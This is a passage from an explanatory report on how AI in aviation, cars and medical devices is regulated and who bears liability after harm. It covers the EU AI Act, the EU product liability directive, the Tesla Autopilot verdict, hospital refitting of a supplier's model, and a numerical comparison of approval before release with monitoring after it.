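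The first proposal is a general framework. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*), but it is not known to have been published. Until the rules are final, applicants can use the second issue of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, to see what the agency is likely to expect.

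The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan rather than a rule. The agency intends to start with low-risk uses and build on experience. The roadmap distinguishes a model that has finished learning before it enters service from one that keeps learning in flight. Engineers can at least test a finished model in the form in which it will fly. The roadmap also advises engineers not to treat AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design and operate the system.

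ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe are the same planned standard on developing aircraft equipment with machine learning. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019. They opened the draft for comments in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). A presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) that month gave a publication target of June 2026; EUROCAE's *WG-114* page had listed 31 December 2026. Neither body is known to have published the final standard.

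After publication, the FAA and EASA would still have to accept the standard before makers could use it for certification, as they did with DO-178C for ordinary software. This takes more time, but it lets the authorities exclude uses for which the standard is too weak.

### One EU law, three sectors

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, suitable training data, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security. These duties apply directly to a medical AI device if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Many medical AI devices require this assessment, so their makers will have to meet both laws.

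The Act's duties apply to cars and aircraft only indirectly, through the European Commission, which must take them into account when it writes new rules under existing vehicle and aviation law. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its rulemaking, describes the work as a response to the Act. This approach lets aviation specialists adapt a general requirement such as human oversight to a cockpit, where a pilot may have only seconds to respond. However, the requirements have no direct force in either sector until the specific rules are written.

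An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties, which were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, including the triage of emergency patients and safety components in the electricity supply. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

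The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies need would not be ready in time. This is a fair reason, since companies cannot easily prepare to meet standards that have not been defined. Existing device law still applies, but patients will wait longer for specific requirements on training data and logs.

### Who pays after an accident

Regulators try to prevent accidents, while liability law determines who pays for them. In the EU, a new product liability directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and the previous law still covers older products. The directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI software that runs on a remote server. It excludes free open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

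An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The maker can also be liable for a defect that comes from an update, or from continued learning under its control.

A patient would find it very difficult to prove a defect in a neural network, so the directive lets courts order the maker to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the claim is likely to be true.

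Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A wrong answer does not automatically meet that test, because every cancer screening method misses some cancers. A patient would have a stronger case if the software missed far more cancers than its maker had stated, or failed on a scanner that the maker had approved.

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Under Supreme Court decisions, full premarket approval protects a device maker from many such claims, but clearance based on similarity to an existing device generally does not. Most AI devices were cleared this way, so patients can usually sue the makers.

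### The verdict against Tesla

The best-known US verdict on driving software concerns Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, and while he was bent down looking for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

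In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The award against Tesla had three parts:

$19.5 million (Benavides' estate) + $23.1 million (Angulo) + $200 million (punitive) = $242.6 million

The first two amounts are Tesla's one-third share of about $129 million in compensation for the harm. Punitive damages are meant to punish the company and deter others.

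In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She found that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in August 2026. The company had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement and faces dozens of similar cases, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

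Tesla's supporters make two main arguments. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) points out that the jury held the driver mainly responsible, and denies that Tesla's conduct was reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce oppose a legal duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry.

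The argument for the verdict is that a carmaker can foresee that drivers will pay less attention when a car seems to drive itself. If so, distraction is one of the hazards the carmaker has to design for, as it is under ISO 21448. The jury still assigned two-thirds of the blame to McGee, so it did not treat the software as an excuse for him.

Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to reverse the verdict against Tesla or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the limit is based on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation, punitive damages would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. If it is based on the full $129 million, the limit would be $387 million, too high to reduce the punitive damages.

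A jury verdict does not bind other courts, so the appeal decision will matter more for future cases. A driverless car has no driver to take two-thirds of the blame, so the company that built or operates the car would probably bear more of the cost, unless another road user caused the crash.

### When a hospital changes a supplier's model

No court is known to have decided who pays when a hospital refits a supplier's model and the new version injures a patient. Several groups are debating how liability for clinical AI should work, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). General principles suggest that the answer depends on who caused the fault and whether the supplier could foresee the change:

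| What happened | Who would more likely pay |
|---|---|
| The hospital used the model unchanged, and it failed on patients it was meant for | Supplier |
| The hospital followed the supplier's fitting instructions, which did not warn about small samples | Supplier, perhaps with the hospital |
| The hospital fitted the model to records with wrong labels | Hospital |
| The hospital set the alarm threshold far above the recommended range | Hospital |
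| The hospital used a model for adults on children, against the instructions | Hospital |

In many US states, a maker has a defence if the buyer substantially changed the product in a way the maker could not foresee. That defence would be weak for a product such as version 2 of Epic's sepsis score, which Epic designed for customers to fit to their own patients. A hospital can also be liable for negligence if it skipped a reasonable local test.

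EU law is more explicit. Under the liability directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then puts it into service or on the market, can be liable as its manufacturer. They can avoid liability by showing that the damage came from a part they did not change. This defence is hard to use with a neural network, because retraining can change every weight.

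The AI Act similarly gives a hospital the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. A change does not count as substantial if the original provider planned it and included it in the first assessment. A supplier that wants hospitals to customise its model therefore has good reason to define the permitted changes in advance, much as it would in a US change plan.

Hospitals should keep every version of a model's parameters, the data used to fit each version, and the scores it produced. Otherwise, the next refit could overwrite the version that made an error, and nobody could establish whether the supplier or the hospital caused it. Contracts can also state who monitors the model and who pays for its errors, though such terms generally do not remove a patient's right to sue.

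### Approval before use or monitoring after release

Requiring approval before release can stop a dangerous product before it injures anyone. The argument for monitoring products after release is that no earlier test includes every situation, and that delaying a good product also leads to deaths it would have prevented.

Suppose hospitals would use a new model on 100,000 patients a month. A good version prevents one death per 10,000 patients, and a bad one causes one extra death per 1,000. A year-long trial would reliably tell them apart. Without a trial, monitoring would detect a bad version after three months.

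- If the model is good, waiting for the trial costs 120 lives.
- If it is bad, releasing it at once costs 300 lives.

Let *q* be the chance that the model is bad. Waiting is better if:

300 × q > 120 × (1 − q), or q > 0.29

If monitoring takes a year to detect the problem, releasing a bad model early causes 1,200 deaths, and waiting is better whenever *q* is above 0.09. Monitoring is therefore a good substitute for prior evidence only if it works quickly. It can do so for cars, because a crash is usually obvious and the company must report it. It works poorly for a sepsis score that wrongly stays low, because the error may go unnoticed.

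The case for approval is also stronger when a failure could be catastrophic, as in an airliner, or when the people at risk may not have agreed to take part, like pedestrians near a driverless car. The same is true when a single fault could affect thousands of copies of a model before anyone can correct it. The case for monitoring is stronger when a failure does little harm, staff notice it quickly, and they can easily return to an earlier version.

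Regulators can combine these approaches. Aviation authorities require approval and also investigate accidents, and the UN's car rules require an assessment before sale and reporting afterwards. A change plan also combines approaches, because the FDA approves the tests once and the maker applies them to each new version.

By the same logic, the FDA should not accept weaker evidence before release unless monitoring is compulsory and the maker must withdraw the device once a set limit is reached. Otherwise, a company has an incentive to promise monitoring and then look for problems slowly. The largest gap is in models that US hospitals build for themselves. These generally need no federal approval before use, and there is no federal system for reporting the cases they miss afterwards.
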